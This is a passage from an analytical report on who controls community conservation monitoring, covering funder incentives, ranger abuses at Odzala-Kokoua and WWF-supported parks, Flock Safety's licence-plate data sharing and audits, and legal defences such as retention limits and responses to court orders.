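Reporting targets probably have the most influence. If a funder requires a project to report how many snares it removed but not how many farms it helped, a coordinator with one vehicle will tend to use it to look for snares. Enforcement figures are also easy to produce. African Parks (2026), a nonprofit that manages 24 protected areas in 13 African countries with their governments, counted 310,185 patrol days, 25,000 snares and 235 confiscated weapons for 2025. It also surveys residents' attitudes, but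 that takes far more work than adding up the snares in a patrol log.

Funders can also exert control by requiring data transfers, for example by releasing each quarter's money only after the project uploads its records. The funder may only want proof that patrols took place, but full records also contain people's faces and rangers' positions. The village can refuse to hand them over, but then its monitors go unpaid.

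A funder's choice of vendor still affects the community after the grant ends. Suppose a foundation pays for 20 networked cameras from a supplier it already works with, and the supplier charges $15 a month for each. The village starts with that supplier's default settings, and when the grant ends, it must pay $3,600 a year or lose the alerts.

Renewal dates affect what people report. If a one-year grant comes up for renewal in its ninth month and the maize ripens in the tenth, the worst crop damage happens too late to affect the renewal decision. A coordinator who learns in the eighth month that a ranger has beaten someone also has a strong reason to wait a few weeks before telling the funder.

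### Common agency

Economists call it *common agency* when several principals separately pay one agent. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston gave the theory its standard form in 1986. The main difficulty with a single principal is rewarding work that the principal can't fully observe, but when there are several, each one's reward also changes how much the agent does for the others.

Suppose a foundation pays a village monitor $12 for each snare, which takes four hours to find. The village pays $4 for each visit to record crop damage, which takes two hours. If the monitor works 40 hours a week, spends s of them looking for snares and earns f dollars per crop visit, the week's pay is

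12 × s/4 + f × (40 − s)/2.

Snares therefore pay $3 an hour and crop visits pay f/2. At the village's fee of $4, each hour moved from snares to crops costs the monitor a dollar. A monitor who cares only about pay finds 10 snares, earns $120 and makes no crop visits, although the village has offered to pay for them. Raising the fee to $5 doesn't change what the monitor does. At $6 the two jobs pay the same, and above $6 the monitor stops looking for snares.

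The foundation can then raise its own fee, and the village will usually run out of money first. If the village offers $7 per visit, a snare fee of $15 wins the monitor back, and the foundation now pays $150 a week for the same 10 snares.

Software can change how well one task pays relative to another, even if the fees stay the same. If a prediction map cuts the search time to two hours, searching for snares pays $6 an hour, and the village has to offer $12 per visit to compete. The foundation may have paid for the map only to save time.

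Real monitors are less single-minded, since some of the damaged fields belong to their relatives. Snares also become harder to find as monitors remove them, and once each takes six hours to find, the original fees pay equally well. Another flaw of paying by the snare is that a monitor can make one from wire and claim the fee for finding it.

The two principals could instead pay the monitor $3 an hour for either task and agree on a timetable. With 24 hours on snares and 16 on crops, the same $120 would buy six snares and eight visits. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed wage can work better when some tasks are hard to measure, because strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. A fixed wage gives the monitor less reason to hurry, so someone has to check the work. Farmers can easily confirm whether a visit happened.

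Another option is to reward something both the funder and the village want. Around Liwonde National Park in Malawi, African Parks offers incentives to residents' groups that protect the electric fence between elephants and fields. An intact fence protects both maize and elephants, so a monitor who guards it doesn't have to choose between the village and the funder. By 2025, 27 groups were looking after 126 km of fence. African Parks reports a 39% fall in wire theft, a 36% fall in snaring and an 18% fall in animal breakouts. The park was building a stronger fence at the same time, so the groups' work may not explain all of these declines.

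### Abuse at Odzala-Kokoua

Common agency models mainly concern the agent's effort. Armed enforcement adds a more serious risk that funders may keep paying for patrols that hurt people. Odzala-Kokoua National Park in the Republic of Congo is a well-documented case, though none of the accounts links the abuse there to AI. The case is relevant because it concerns who is accountable for armed guards, a question that would also arise if those guards received AI alerts.

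African Parks has managed Odzala-Kokoua since 2010 under an agreement with the forestry ministry. About 30,000 people live in 54 villages in and around the park. Some are Baka, an Indigenous people who hunt, fish and gather in the forest. In January 2024 the Daily Mail published allegations that the park's rangers, known as ecoguards, had beaten and raped Baka people.

Mongabay's *African Parks vows to investigate allegations of abuse at Congolese park* (2024) reports that African Parks said it had learned of the allegations from a letter that the Indigenous rights group Survival International sent to a board member in 2023. But a Congolese civil society group had publicly accused rangers of "acts of torture" in 2022. Survival International says in its *FAQ on the Baka, African Parks & Survival's campaign* that it raised concerns with the park's manager in 2013 and published a report on the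 abuse in 2017.

African Parks hired Omnia Strategy, a London law firm, to investigate. Mongabay reports that Omnia's team made four trips to the country over 16 months, interviewed about 180 people and reviewed events from 2010 to 2024. The interviewees included possible victims, ecoguards and officials. Omnia looked into 21 allegations, including rape, torture and unlawful killing, according to CP24's *African charity linked to Prince Harry admits abuses against Indigenous* (2025).

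On 8 May 2025 African Parks (2025) acknowledged that "in some incidents, human rights abuses have occurred" and that its systems had been inadequate, particularly in its early years at the park. It did not release Omnia's report, and when Mongabay repeatedly asked for it, African Parks referred the reporters to its statement. The public and any funder that has seen only the statement therefore can't tell how many of the 21 allegations Omnia upheld or which managers knew about them.

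Survival International also withheld information when African Parks wanted more details about individual victims, in its case because, it said, the victims had spoken in confidence and feared reprisals. One man told its researchers that he was held captive and beaten for nine hours because he had complained to the park authorities after guards raped his wife. Survival also argues that African Parks already knew enough to act. The refusal is understandable, but disciplining a particular guard is hard without names and dates. A funder could pay for a lawyer whom the victims choose, who would hold their names and share them only with an investigator they accept.

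### What has changed since the inquiry

African Parks promised an Indigenous Peoples Plan for Odzala, a review of where residents may hunt and gather, a framework for providing remedy to victims, and a panel of African judges and human rights specialists to oversee investigations of serious complaints. In *Conservation Built on Human Rights*, it also committed to quarterly progress reports to donors and annual independent audits for three years. In October 2025, African Parks' chief executive, Peter Fearnhead, wrote in *Project Bomoko* that the Republic of Congo had no framework for compensating victims or otherwise making amends, and that some actions might take longer than expected.

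By the end of 2025 African Parks had appointed the panel, and its board had set up a committee on rights and safeguards. According to African Parks, two independent studies, one of them commissioned by a donor, found better adherence to human rights standards and a stronger complaints system at Odzala. The park also built 15 water points and paid 126 farmers a total of $28,572, about $227 each on average, for crops that wildlife had damaged. But African Parks' account of the year at Odzala doesn't give the number of abuse victims it compensated or guards it disciplined, so donors can't tell from it whether anyone the guards beat received anything.

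The chain of command also makes it harder for a donor to know whom to hold responsible. AllAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026) reports that the park filled its last key management posts in 2026, after nearly two years. The forestry ministry seconded three officers under its agreement with African Parks, including the new head of the anti-poaching department. Foreign money reaches the ecoguards through a nonprofit, but a state officer leads their department.

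### The WWF panel and its funders

WWF had faced similar questions in 2019, after press reports of murder, rape and torture by rangers in parks it supported. It appointed a panel of three experts, led by a former UN human rights chief. The panel's report, *Embedding Human Rights in Nature Conservation* (Pillay, Knox and MacKinnon, 2020), examined WWF's role in six countries, not the guilt of individual rangers. The panel found no evidence that WWF staff had directed or taken part in abuse, but it found that the organisation had often failed to act on allegations it heard. This case, too, concerns armed enforcement and doesn't show that AI caused the abuse.

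In Cameroon, WWF staff heard allegations of beatings as early as 2008, but the office had no action plan to address them until 2016. Although WWF didn't appoint or command the ecoguards, it could refuse to fund proposed patrols, which gave it considerable influence over those patrols. It also supplied equipment and paid bonuses. The executive summary doesn't explain what the bonuses rewarded, so they aren't evidence of payment per arrest.

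At Salonga National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo, field staff reported alleged abuses to senior WWF officials in December 2016. Three months later the officials decided to investigate but never did, apparently because they expected the state parks agency to resist. WWF's money gave it limited leverage over the agency because it also needed the agency's cooperation. Pillay and colleagues concluded that the WWF organisations in Germany and the United States, which had helped pay for the work at Salonga, should have shared responsibility for making sure that work met WWF's human rights commitments.

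WWF published the panel's report, so critics could challenge it. Minority Rights Group's *Violent Conservation* offers an alternative summary, arguing that the official one obscured the findings about WWF. Rainforest Foundation UK's joint statement *Excusing conservation wrongs?* (2020) complains that the panel found WWF culpable without assigning blame. Outsiders can't test Omnia's conclusions in the same way, and a guard whom Omnia cleared can't cite its findings.

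In May 2020, before the WWF panel reported, the European Union suspended funding for Messok Dja, a protected area that WWF was helping to create in the Republic of Congo. Survival International, which had lobbied for the suspension, reported it in *EU suspends funding to WWF's flagship African project after persistent abuses* (2020).

The major funders African Parks lists for Odzala in 2025 include the US State Department, the US Fish and Wildlife Service and the Legacy Landscapes Fund, which the German government helped establish. African Parks mentions the donor's review in its account of the park, but no suspension over the abuse. In 2025 the US government canceled more than $8 million a year in funding for African Parks, but the organization describes this as part of a wider shift in international funding, not as a penalty for the abuse at Odzala.

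### Terms to put in the grant

A village has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the funder still needs a project to support. The requirements below are proposals. Grant agreements are seldom public, so "none found" is weak evidence that no agreement includes a term.

| Term | What it would require | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| No pay per arrest | Fixed wages; bonuses only for results residents also want | No explicit ban found; Liwonde's fence groups show an alternative |
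| No raw data on people | Monthly totals for the funder; an auditor checks samples on site | None found in a funder's terms |
| Community approval of metrics | The village accepts or rejects each target before signing and at renewal | None found |
| Publication of inquiries | A redacted report within 90 days of completion | WWF published its panel's report; no grant clause found |
| Defined grounds for suspension | A closed list of events, with deadlines and a named decision-maker | WWF's 2020 commitment on funding agreements comes close |
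| Money to wind down or continue | Six months of costs, paid in at the start | None found |

The ban on pay per arrest should also cover pay per alert and rewards in kind, such as extra leave. A monitor who earns a dollar for every confirmed picture of an intruder will want a lower detection threshold and a camera on the busiest path.

A funder can still detect fraud without receiving the raw data. An auditor could visit the community's office twice a year, choose 50 alerts at random and compare the pictures with the patrol log, without taking copies. The auditor would sometimes see people's faces, but the funder wouldn't accumulate pictures of them.

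At Chinko in the Central African Republic, residents choose the priorities for new community funds through governance structures they selected themselves, according to African Parks. That gives them real influence over the funds, but it doesn't let them approve the metrics used to judge the rangers' success. A village could ask for measures of its own, such as the number of farms visited within a day of a raid and the number of residents stopped without cause. Someone other than the rangers should collect the second figure. Peru's paid community monitors show that people outside the ranger force can gather useful data.

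The duty to publish an inquiry's report has to exist before the inquiry begins, because managers have more reason to keep an embarrassing report private once they have read it. Witnesses still need protection, so the investigator should remove identifying details, and the victims' lawyer should check the edited report. A funder could pay the investigator directly so that the organisation under investigation doesn't control the fee.

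WWF (2020) promised to write its human rights commitments into funding agreements. If its negotiations with a government in a high-risk country left a significant human rights risk, the terms would go to a senior committee or the international board for approval. The committee can approve the risk, so this isn't quite a red line. For Salonga, the panel had recommended a stricter approach, in which WWF would make clear that it couldn't keep supporting ecoguards without effective ways to monitor them, investigate allegations and discipline offenders.

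Money for winding down a project is the easiest term to put a figure on. If a three-year project costs $5,000 a month, six months would come to $30,000, or one sixth of the $180,000 total. The village and an independent trustee could hold this sum in an account that the funder can't withdraw from. It would pay for notice periods, exporting and deleting data, and taking down cameras. Alternatively, it could keep elephant warnings running while the village looks for another funder.

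### When to suspend funds

Survival International wants funders to stop paying for any conservation that violently excludes Indigenous peoples from their land. Its director told Mongabay that this model is the root of the problem and that Omnia's inquiry didn't address it. If so, better training for guards won't be enough while they are still paid to keep the Baka out of the forest.

Some who condemned the abuse did not ask for funding to stop. Rainforest Foundation UK's *African Parks acknowledges multiple human rights violations* (2025) reports that the Congolese group Centre d'Actions pour le Développement recommended an accessible complaints system, full compensation for victims, and accountability for the guards responsible. Pillay and colleagues also held that continuing to support ecoguards after hearing allegations doesn't necessarily breach human rights standards. For them, the key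 issue was whether WWF did enough to prevent abuse, respond to it and provide a remedy.

Cutting off all support can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In 2025 the Odzala project paid the salaries of 14 teachers and helped 4,309 people get free medical care. Unpaid guards may also keep their weapons but lose any supervision they had, and poachers can return when patrols stop. Fearnhead regrets that African Parks left Omo National Park in Ethiopia in 2008 under pressure from an advocacy group, because he says sugar-cane plantations covered much of it within years. He has an obvious interest in that argument, and African Parks might not have been able to stop the plantations by staying, but a withdrawal elsewhere could still lead to a similar loss.

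The American cuts are a partial test of what happens when a funder withdraws. African Parks reports that it closed its overall funding gap of $25.4 million by November 2025, kept operating and cut no jobs. But the lost $8 million a year was only about 6% of the $139 million it spent across its parks and rhino programme, whereas a village project with one funder would lose all its funding.

Funders also take a side if they keep paying in full during a long investigation, because managers learn that abuse won't reduce their funding. Survival reported, in a statement carried by Scoop, that rangers beat a group of Baka women and children while Omnia was still investigating.

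A better arrangement would divide the budget in advance so that a funder can stop part of it. Suppose $2,000 of the example's $5,000 a month pays for patrol fuel, equipment and alerts about people, and the other $3,000 pays for wages, clinics and crop protection. After a credible allegation of serious violence, the accused guards would come off duty at once, on basic pay, and the $2,000 would be frozen within a week. The accused unit would stop receiving alerts about people, but farmers would still get elephant warnings and the other staff their wages. The managers would have 30 days to appoint an investigator acceptable to the victims. If they failed, the frozen money would go to the victims' legal and medical costs.

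The arbiter named in the founding agreement should decide within 14 days whether the freeze continues, so that a funder can't use a vague allegation to win an argument about camera sites. A disagreement with the village over settings or a missed target for snares should never be grounds for suspension. In a real emergency, some residents may lose protection from poachers or raiders during the freeze, so the arbiter could let a different unit patrol with an outside observer.

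Even a well-designed freeze can only stop the funder's payments for fuel and bonuses. The funder can't dismiss or prosecute a guard whom the state employs, so the ministry has to sign the suspension terms too. The funder should insist on that before it makes the first payment.

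## Limiting what states can take or order

A ministry's signed agreement protects a community less than a foundation's, because a government can change the law or declare an emergency, and a village can't switch to a different state. Still, few communities can do without the state. Village monitors can photograph an illegal logging camp, but in most countries they can't seize the trucks or put anyone on trial. One of Ostrom's eight principles is that governments should at least not challenge local users' right to make their own rules. Many communities also need the state to enforce those rules, since a ban on outsiders' chainsaws has little effect if the police never come.

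Police who do come may ask for pictures of everyone the cameras recorded, not just the loggers, or tell the village to look out for someone who has nothing to do with the forest. Sometimes the officers themselves are breaking the law.

### Four routes to the data

A state can get a community's data in four main ways:

- Voluntary sharing: someone hands over the data because an official asked, for example when a monitor sends a photo to a police officer he knows.
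- Access through a shared network: officials search the data themselves, using a permission that somebody set earlier. Nobody decides on the particular request.
- Legal compulsion: a court or authorised official orders whoever holds the data to produce them. The recipient risks a penalty for refusing but can often ask a judge to narrow the order.
- Seizure: officers take the camera, phone or hard drive, with or without legal authority.

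Communities tend to worry most about the last two. But the best-documented case of secondary use is licence plate readers in American towns, where most of the known problems came from the first two and officials did not need a warrant.

### How Flock Safety's network works

Flock Safety, founded in 2017, sells cameras that photograph every passing car. Its software turns each picture into text in a central database, which police can search by plate number or by details such as colour, a roof rack or a bumper sticker. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, put the company's network at more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. Customers include police, shops, neighbourhood associations and, in Washington state, three Tribal governments.

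Each customer controls its own cameras and can keep the data private or share it with named agencies, with police in the same state or within a certain distance, or with police nationwide. Sharing is attractive because a stolen car rarely stays in one town, and a department that opens its cameras can often search its neighbours' in return. A neighbourhood association gets less in return, because it can send its pictures to the police automatically but, according to Flock, can't search police cameras.

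A police department may not know how many camera networks it can search. In Renton, Washington, the sharing report listed 91 organisations that let the police search their cameras, but the log showed officers' searches covering up to 6,511 networks.

### How the immigration searches came to light

Flock requires officers to type a reason for each search. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police were searching on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Officers had typed "ICE" or "illegal immigration" in the reason field. Many officers type "investigation" instead, which would have hidden the purpose of these searches.

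The Washington researchers then requested records from 48 police agencies in the state, where the law bars local forces from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. They reviewed records from 35 and found three kinds of access:

- Front door: at least eight agencies had opened their cameras directly to the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025.
- Back door: the Border Patrol searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it.
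- Side door: an officer with access ran a search for an agency without it. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches marked "ICE" across 89 networks.

The logs also recorded a search by a Texas sheriff's office that covered cameras in Prosser, Washington. The reason given was "had an abortion, search for female".

Three agencies, in Kittitas County, Mount Vernon and Olympia, appeared to have escaped both the Border Patrol's searches and searches on behalf of immigration agencies. The UW Center for Human Rights suggests they escaped because they shared only with other agencies in Washington, but evidence in its own appendix makes this doubtful. Kittitas's sharing report included organisations outside the state, and the researchers had only one month of its search logs. Prosser and Renton listed no organisations outside the state, yet the Border Patrol searched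 both. One possible explanation is a nationwide search option, which an administrator can turn on with a single checkbox and which may not show up in the list of partners. A town therefore needs to compare its settings with its search logs.

Many towns hadn't done so. Five cities refused to release their logs of outside searches, arguing that the logs weren't public records because their police had never reviewed them. GovTech's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies* reports that officials at three departments learned of the Border Patrol's searches from the researchers. Kent Reporter's *Kent Police change access to Flock cameras after UW report* describes how the police in Kent, Auburn and Renton changed their access settings after the study came out.

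Flock Safety disputed the study the next day in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), saying that customers own their data and have complete control over sharing, and that the researchers never contacted the company. It had removed federal agencies from statewide and nationwide searches months earlier, and had added filters that block searches containing certain words where state law forbids the search's purpose. It also said it knew of no credible case in which anyone had used its technology to prosecute a woman for reproductive healthcare. According to the researchers, police in the Texas case had considered charges.

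The first of these changes deals with part of the back door. The filters are weaker because an officer can get past them by typing a vaguer reason. A vaguer reason would also leave out the kind of evidence that exposed the searches.

### What the audits found

Illinois bans the use of licence plate data for immigration enforcement. In August 2025 its secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, checked a sample of 12 local police agencies and found that US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had gained access to Illinois cameras. *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025) quotes his office as saying that the access was part of a pilot programme Flock's leaders didn't know about. Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide. MCAC's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* notes that Giannoulias did not say the agency had been looking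 for immigration-related information, so the audit did not establish the purpose of the improper access.

Changing suppliers might not have helped. Soon afterwards, Giannoulias found that Forest Park's police, who used a Motorola system, were sharing data with the same federal agency, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*. The Illinois Times reported that Springfield decided to keep Flock despite the first audit.

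California bars its police from sharing plate data with any agency outside the state, including federal ones. *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) reports that San Francisco's police found 299 illegal searches of their data over a year. The police chief said immigration agencies had not searched the data directly, but it was unclear whether those who did had passed anything on. An earlier news investigation had counted 1.6 million searches by out-of-state agencies between 2024 and 2025. The two counts may not be comparable, but if they are, tighter settings stopped nearly all of the searches.

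Elsewhere in the state the numbers are much larger. *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1*, published in November 2026 by the anti-surveillance group Secure Justice, covers ten agencies in northern California. Out-of-state or federal agencies had searched the data of nine. The tenth, Napa, released only one month of logs. Out-of-state and federal agencies made 665,365 of the 1,924,949 outside searches in Rohnert Park, or 34.6%, but only 0.0013% of those in Grass Valley. Every network included in a search logs it, so an officer in Houston looking for one car adds a search to the logs of many towns. The figures therefore show how open the networks were to outside agencies, not how many people those agencies were looking for in Rohnert Park.

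Atlanta audited its own officers instead. Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, reports that the city checked 115,578 searches and flagged 0.07% of them, about 79, for further review. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because an officer who looks up his former wife and enters a plausible reason may not be flagged. Some of the 79 flagged searches may also have been legitimate.

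A town's audit of its own staff also leaves out most of the people who can search its cameras. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits and software that looks for unusual searches, but DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out that neither covers outside agencies. Bluffton can see that an outside officer typed "burglary" as the reason for a search, but it can't check that officer's case file. DeFlock campaigns against the cameras, but this limitation applies to any shared network.

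### What Flock changed, and the case for the cameras

In August 2026 Flock announced stricter rules for its police customers, who must adopt most of them by 1 January 2027. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes*, list the main ones. Officers will have to tie every search to a case number, and the system will flag emergency overrides for review. Software will look for abnormal searches and lock the user out until the department has investigated. The standard retention period will fall from 30 days to seven, but evidence in a case can be kept longer. A town can also let outside agencies search its data for some offences, such as murder, but not others, such as immigration violations.

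Requiring a case number improves on a free-text reason because an auditor can check whether the case exists and involves that car. But the officer's own department checks this, and a department that is helping ICE has little reason to object. Critics said the changes still left room for abuse, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026).

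Police credit the cameras with helping them find missing people and track suspects in violent crimes. San Francisco's police chief called them helpful while disclosing the illegal searches, and Flock cites their use in hit-and-run, murder and kidnapping cases. Independent researchers disagree about how much the cameras reduce or solve crime, but a searchable record of passing cars very likely helps in some cases.

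These examples justify looking for a particular car in a particular case, but they don't obviously justify letting thousands of agencies search without asking. An out-of-state detective could send the town a case number and a plate, and town staff could run the search. This would delay the search by hours, which would do little harm in a month-old burglary case but would matter in a kidnapping. The town could therefore allow immediate access in emergencies and review each use the next day.

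### The towns that left

TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that, by Secure Justice's count, 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026, 90 of them that August. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* counts decisions to terminate, suspend or not renew a contract, so some of the 214 are temporary. It dates each decision by the vote, announcement or news report rather than by when the cameras were turned off.

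Flock says its new city partnerships in 2026 have outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one. If that ratio applied to the 165 departures Secure Justice had counted so far that year, Flock would have added about 1,650 cities in eight months. But "nonrenewals" may leave out suspensions and contracts that cities ended early. Flock also claimed more than 6,000 communities in October 2025 and more than 5,000 in August 2026, so its published totals don't show whether it gained or lost communities overall.

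The Los Angeles police let their contract with Flock expire in July 2026 during talks over privacy terms, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026). They denied having used the cameras for immigration enforcement and left open the possibility of a new contract. Flock owns the cameras, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract with Flock* (2026), so the end of the contract took away the department's access but didn't by itself remove the cameras.

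San Diego's council went further on 16 November 2026, voting unanimously to end the Flock contract and, according to KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026), to turn off 500 streetlight cameras. Several members had changed their minds around the time it emerged that a police officer may have used the system to track a victim of domestic violence, according to an NBC 7 summary in PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Bowen (2026) reported in October, in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*, that the mayor could veto the move.

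A town can leave its contract because its council signed it and voters can replace the council. People who live beside a national park usually have no council that signed the contract, and they can't vote out whoever did.

### Vehicle scanning around Kruger

Clusters of cameras stand on poles along the electric fence around Kruger National Park in South Africa, and scanners record vehicles on nearby roads. Pulitzer Center's *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia* (2026) quotes a resident, under the pseudonym Anika, who says the scanners logged her truck twice. She now wonders whether driving to a meeting about land rights will get her plate flagged, and says "you start to self‑censor your movements".

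This is thin evidence of a chilling effect on activists. One anonymous person described a fear, which doesn't show that anyone flagged a plate because of a meeting or that fewer people attended. A local community leader told the same reporters that tighter security had made some residents feel "safer and freer". Attendance records from before and after the scanners arrived would be more informative than either remark.

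Her fear has precedent. In research published in 2022, drawing on events up to a decade earlier, the geographer Mbuelo Laura Mashau found that 88.7% of residents surveyed in the village of Justicia and 98.7% in Huntingdon reported armed raids on homes. Those figures concern enforcement in general, not AI. Kruger's spokesperson said the parks agency wasn't aware of the allegations and that its jurisdiction ended at the park boundary. It remains unclear from that reply who may search the records of a scanner on a public road outside the park.

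Annet Tuheisomwe, who heads the prosecution unit of Uganda's wildlife agency, told the Pulitzer Center that the agency handles information confidentially when its devices record something outside a park, and that only people committing crimes should worry. The case of Charles Oyaka, the herder whom a court released for lack of evidence, suggests that others may have reason to worry too. Confidentiality also doesn't stop the agency itself from using the information.

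### Sinangoe's evidence against the state

The A'i Cofán community of Sinangoe, on the Aguarico River in northern Ecuador, used monitoring against a state decision. In 2017 it formed a guard that patrolled its territory and recorded intruders with GPS, camera traps and a drone. In early 2018 the guards found heavy machinery digging for gold along the river. The community learned that the government had granted 20 mining concessions and was processing 32 more, without consulting it.

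The community sued. A local judge ruled in its favour in July 2018, and later that year the provincial court of Sucumbíos upheld the ruling and cancelled all 52 concessions. In January 2022, Ecuador's Constitutional Court confirmed that the community's rights had been violated. It held that the state must consult with the aim of obtaining consent. The state may go ahead with a project without consent only in exceptional cases, and never where the project would impose excessive sacrifices on the community or nature.

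None of this depended on AI, and the rulings were based on the lack of consultation rather than on drone images. The monitoring mattered because patrols found the mining early and the images let the community show judges what was happening on a remote river. The guards answered to the community and recorded machinery and outsiders, not their neighbours, which is close to what Ostrom described.

The case also needed lawyers, a constitutional right to consultation, and judges willing to rule against the government. Where those are missing, the same footage might only identify the people who filmed it. Two of the community's leaders won the Goldman Environmental Prize in 2022, so the case is much better known than cases in which communities filmed miners and lost.

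Evidence against a state should be stored differently from pictures of residents. If the only copy of the mining footage is in the village office, one police raid can destroy the case, so the community should send copies to its lawyers and to an organisation abroad on the day it records the footage. Pictures of people gathering firewood should be copied as little as possible and deleted early. A monitor should therefore separate the two before anything leaves the village, and blur bystanders in the footage the community sends out.

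### What short retention can and can't do

Suppose a town has 50 cameras and each reads 2,000 plates a day, or 100,000 in total. The number of records it holds at any time is

50 × 2,000 × days kept.

A camera network that adds 100,000 records a day holds 3 million if it keeps them for 30 days, 700,000 at Flock's new standard of seven days, and 300,000 at three. Cutting retention from 30 days to three reduces the records of a commuter who passes four cameras a day from 120 to 12. Those 12 may still reveal where she works, but they are much less likely to include a monthly visit to a clinic.

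The shorter retention period protects her only from someone who searches the records later. An agency that copies the database every three days would still collect all 3 million records in a month. The shorter period also has no effect on alerts that go out as soon as a listed car passes.

Records preserved as evidence can also come to outnumber the ordinary records in the database. If officers preserve 1% of each day's reads, or 1,000 records, they will have 365,000 preserved records after a year, compared with 300,000 ordinary ones. This is another reason to delete evidence once its case ends.

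Deleting records early also has a drawback for the town. A family that comes home from a two-week holiday to find the house burgled may get no help from cameras that keep only three days of data. The council has to decide how many such cases it would accept in return for keeping less data on everyone else.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it leaves exposed | Against a lawful order for the data |
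|---|---|---|
| Sharing switched off | Favours by the town's own officers; settings that don't match actual access | Fails |
| Local storage | The drive itself, in a raid or burglary | Fails, but the community receives the order and can contest it |
| Community-held keys | Whoever holds the key, who may face threats | Works against the supplier alone; may fail once the order reaches the key holder |
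| Short retention | Recent records, live alerts and earlier copies | Works only for records already deleted everywhere |
| Published search logs | Everything; misuse shows up afterwards, if at all | Fails |
| Statutory limits | Officials who ignore the law, or a legislature that changes it | Can make the order unlawful, unless a higher law overrides the limit |
| Removal | Old copies, and cameras that others own | Works for the future; fails for any copy that survives |

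A town should start by switching off sharing, which is the easiest defence and would have prevented many of the known searches. It should then read its logs every month, because Renton's experience suggests that the setting may not work as the administrator expects. Side-door searches need a separate rule that forbids officers from searching on another agency's behalf unless that agency could lawfully have made the search itself.

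Statutes offer uneven protection. California has restricted the sharing of license plate reader data since 2015, and its attorney general clarified in 2023 that only California agencies could receive it. Agencies in other states kept searching the data. One city, El Cajon, would not cut them off, so the attorney general took it to court in October 2025. A law works better if it requires regular audits by someone outside the police, as Illinois's experience suggests, and lets the people recorded sue.

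Contracts can undo some of these defences. Secure Justice, a campaign group, graded seven Flock agreements with Californian agencies and gave none an A. It objected to terms that give Flock perpetual licences to local data, discretion to share that data, and the power to change the platform without the town's approval. The grades are not legal rulings, but a council can check for those three terms before signing.

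### When the order is lawful

Local storage and community-held keys mainly change who receives a court order for the data. The community still has no right to ignore a valid order, but receiving it directly helps, because a supplier with thousands of customers has little reason to fight for one village's pictures, and a court may forbid the supplier to tell the village about the order. Storing data in another country doesn't always help. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require an American provider to produce data it controls, even if the data is on a server abroad.

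Encryption has similar limits. If only the council has the key, the supplier can hand over only unreadable files, but it also can't search them for the council. Investigators can then demand the key from the council. In Britain, refusing a lawful notice to disclose a key is a crime, and officials elsewhere may threaten the key holder. A village shouldn't leave a single monitor to hold the key and face those consequences.

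The most reliable protection for anything the system has to record is therefore to delete it before an order arrives. Deletion has to follow a routine schedule, because destroying records after an order arrives can be a crime, and a court can suspend the schedule. A town that deletes everything after three days can truthfully answer that last month's records no longer exist, provided no backup or partner has kept them.

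A state may also order a new use of a system, such as adding a journalist's car to a watch list. If the system already reads plates, someone only has to type in the number. A camera that can only distinguish people from animals is harder to turn against a particular person because it would need new software. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so the courts never settled how far such an order can go. A community can avoid depending on how courts would rule by leaving out face and plate recognition unless its agreed purpose needs them.

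The founding agreement should set out how everyone responds to a demand:

- The supplier refers every request to the community and tells it about any order, unless a court forbids that.
- The community's lawyer, paid from money set aside at the start, checks who issued the order and what it covers.
- The community hands over only what the order requires, such as pictures from the north gate between 2 and 4 a.m. on one date, and asks a judge to narrow anything broader.
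- Staff may share data without an order if someone's life is in immediate danger, and outside reviewers examine the decision the next day.
- The community publishes the number of requests, orders and refusals each year, and tells the people concerned once it lawfully can.

Monitors should also be told never to resist officers who come to seize equipment. They should ask for the officers' names and a receipt, then call the lawyer. Encrypting the memory cards and keeping a copy of the data elsewhere protects it better than arguing with armed officers.

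Compelled disclosure can also help the people a system records. An agency that presents EarthRanger data in court, as Uganda's does, should have to give the defence the rangers' complete track for the day of the arrest, including any positions that suggest they made it outside the park.

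## Testing whether the system works, and for whom

A court can check whether rangers arrested one man in the right place, but it can't determine whether a village's monitoring system has saved any forest or who is worse off because of it. That requires comparing places that have the system with similar places that don't, and recording what happens to people as well as trees. Most tests of community monitoring AI have measured something narrower, such as how many snares rangers found with the help of patrol prediction or how many hours software saved at Warddeken.

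### The trial in the Peruvian Amazon

*Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) describes the most informative test so far, which took place in Loreto, in northern Peru. Slough and colleagues worked with Indigenous federations and Rainforest Foundation US, the nonprofit that designed and ran the monitoring programme. Federation leaders picked 76 of 122 eligible communities after considering local interest, logistics and safety. The average community had 486 people and about 65 square kilometres of land.

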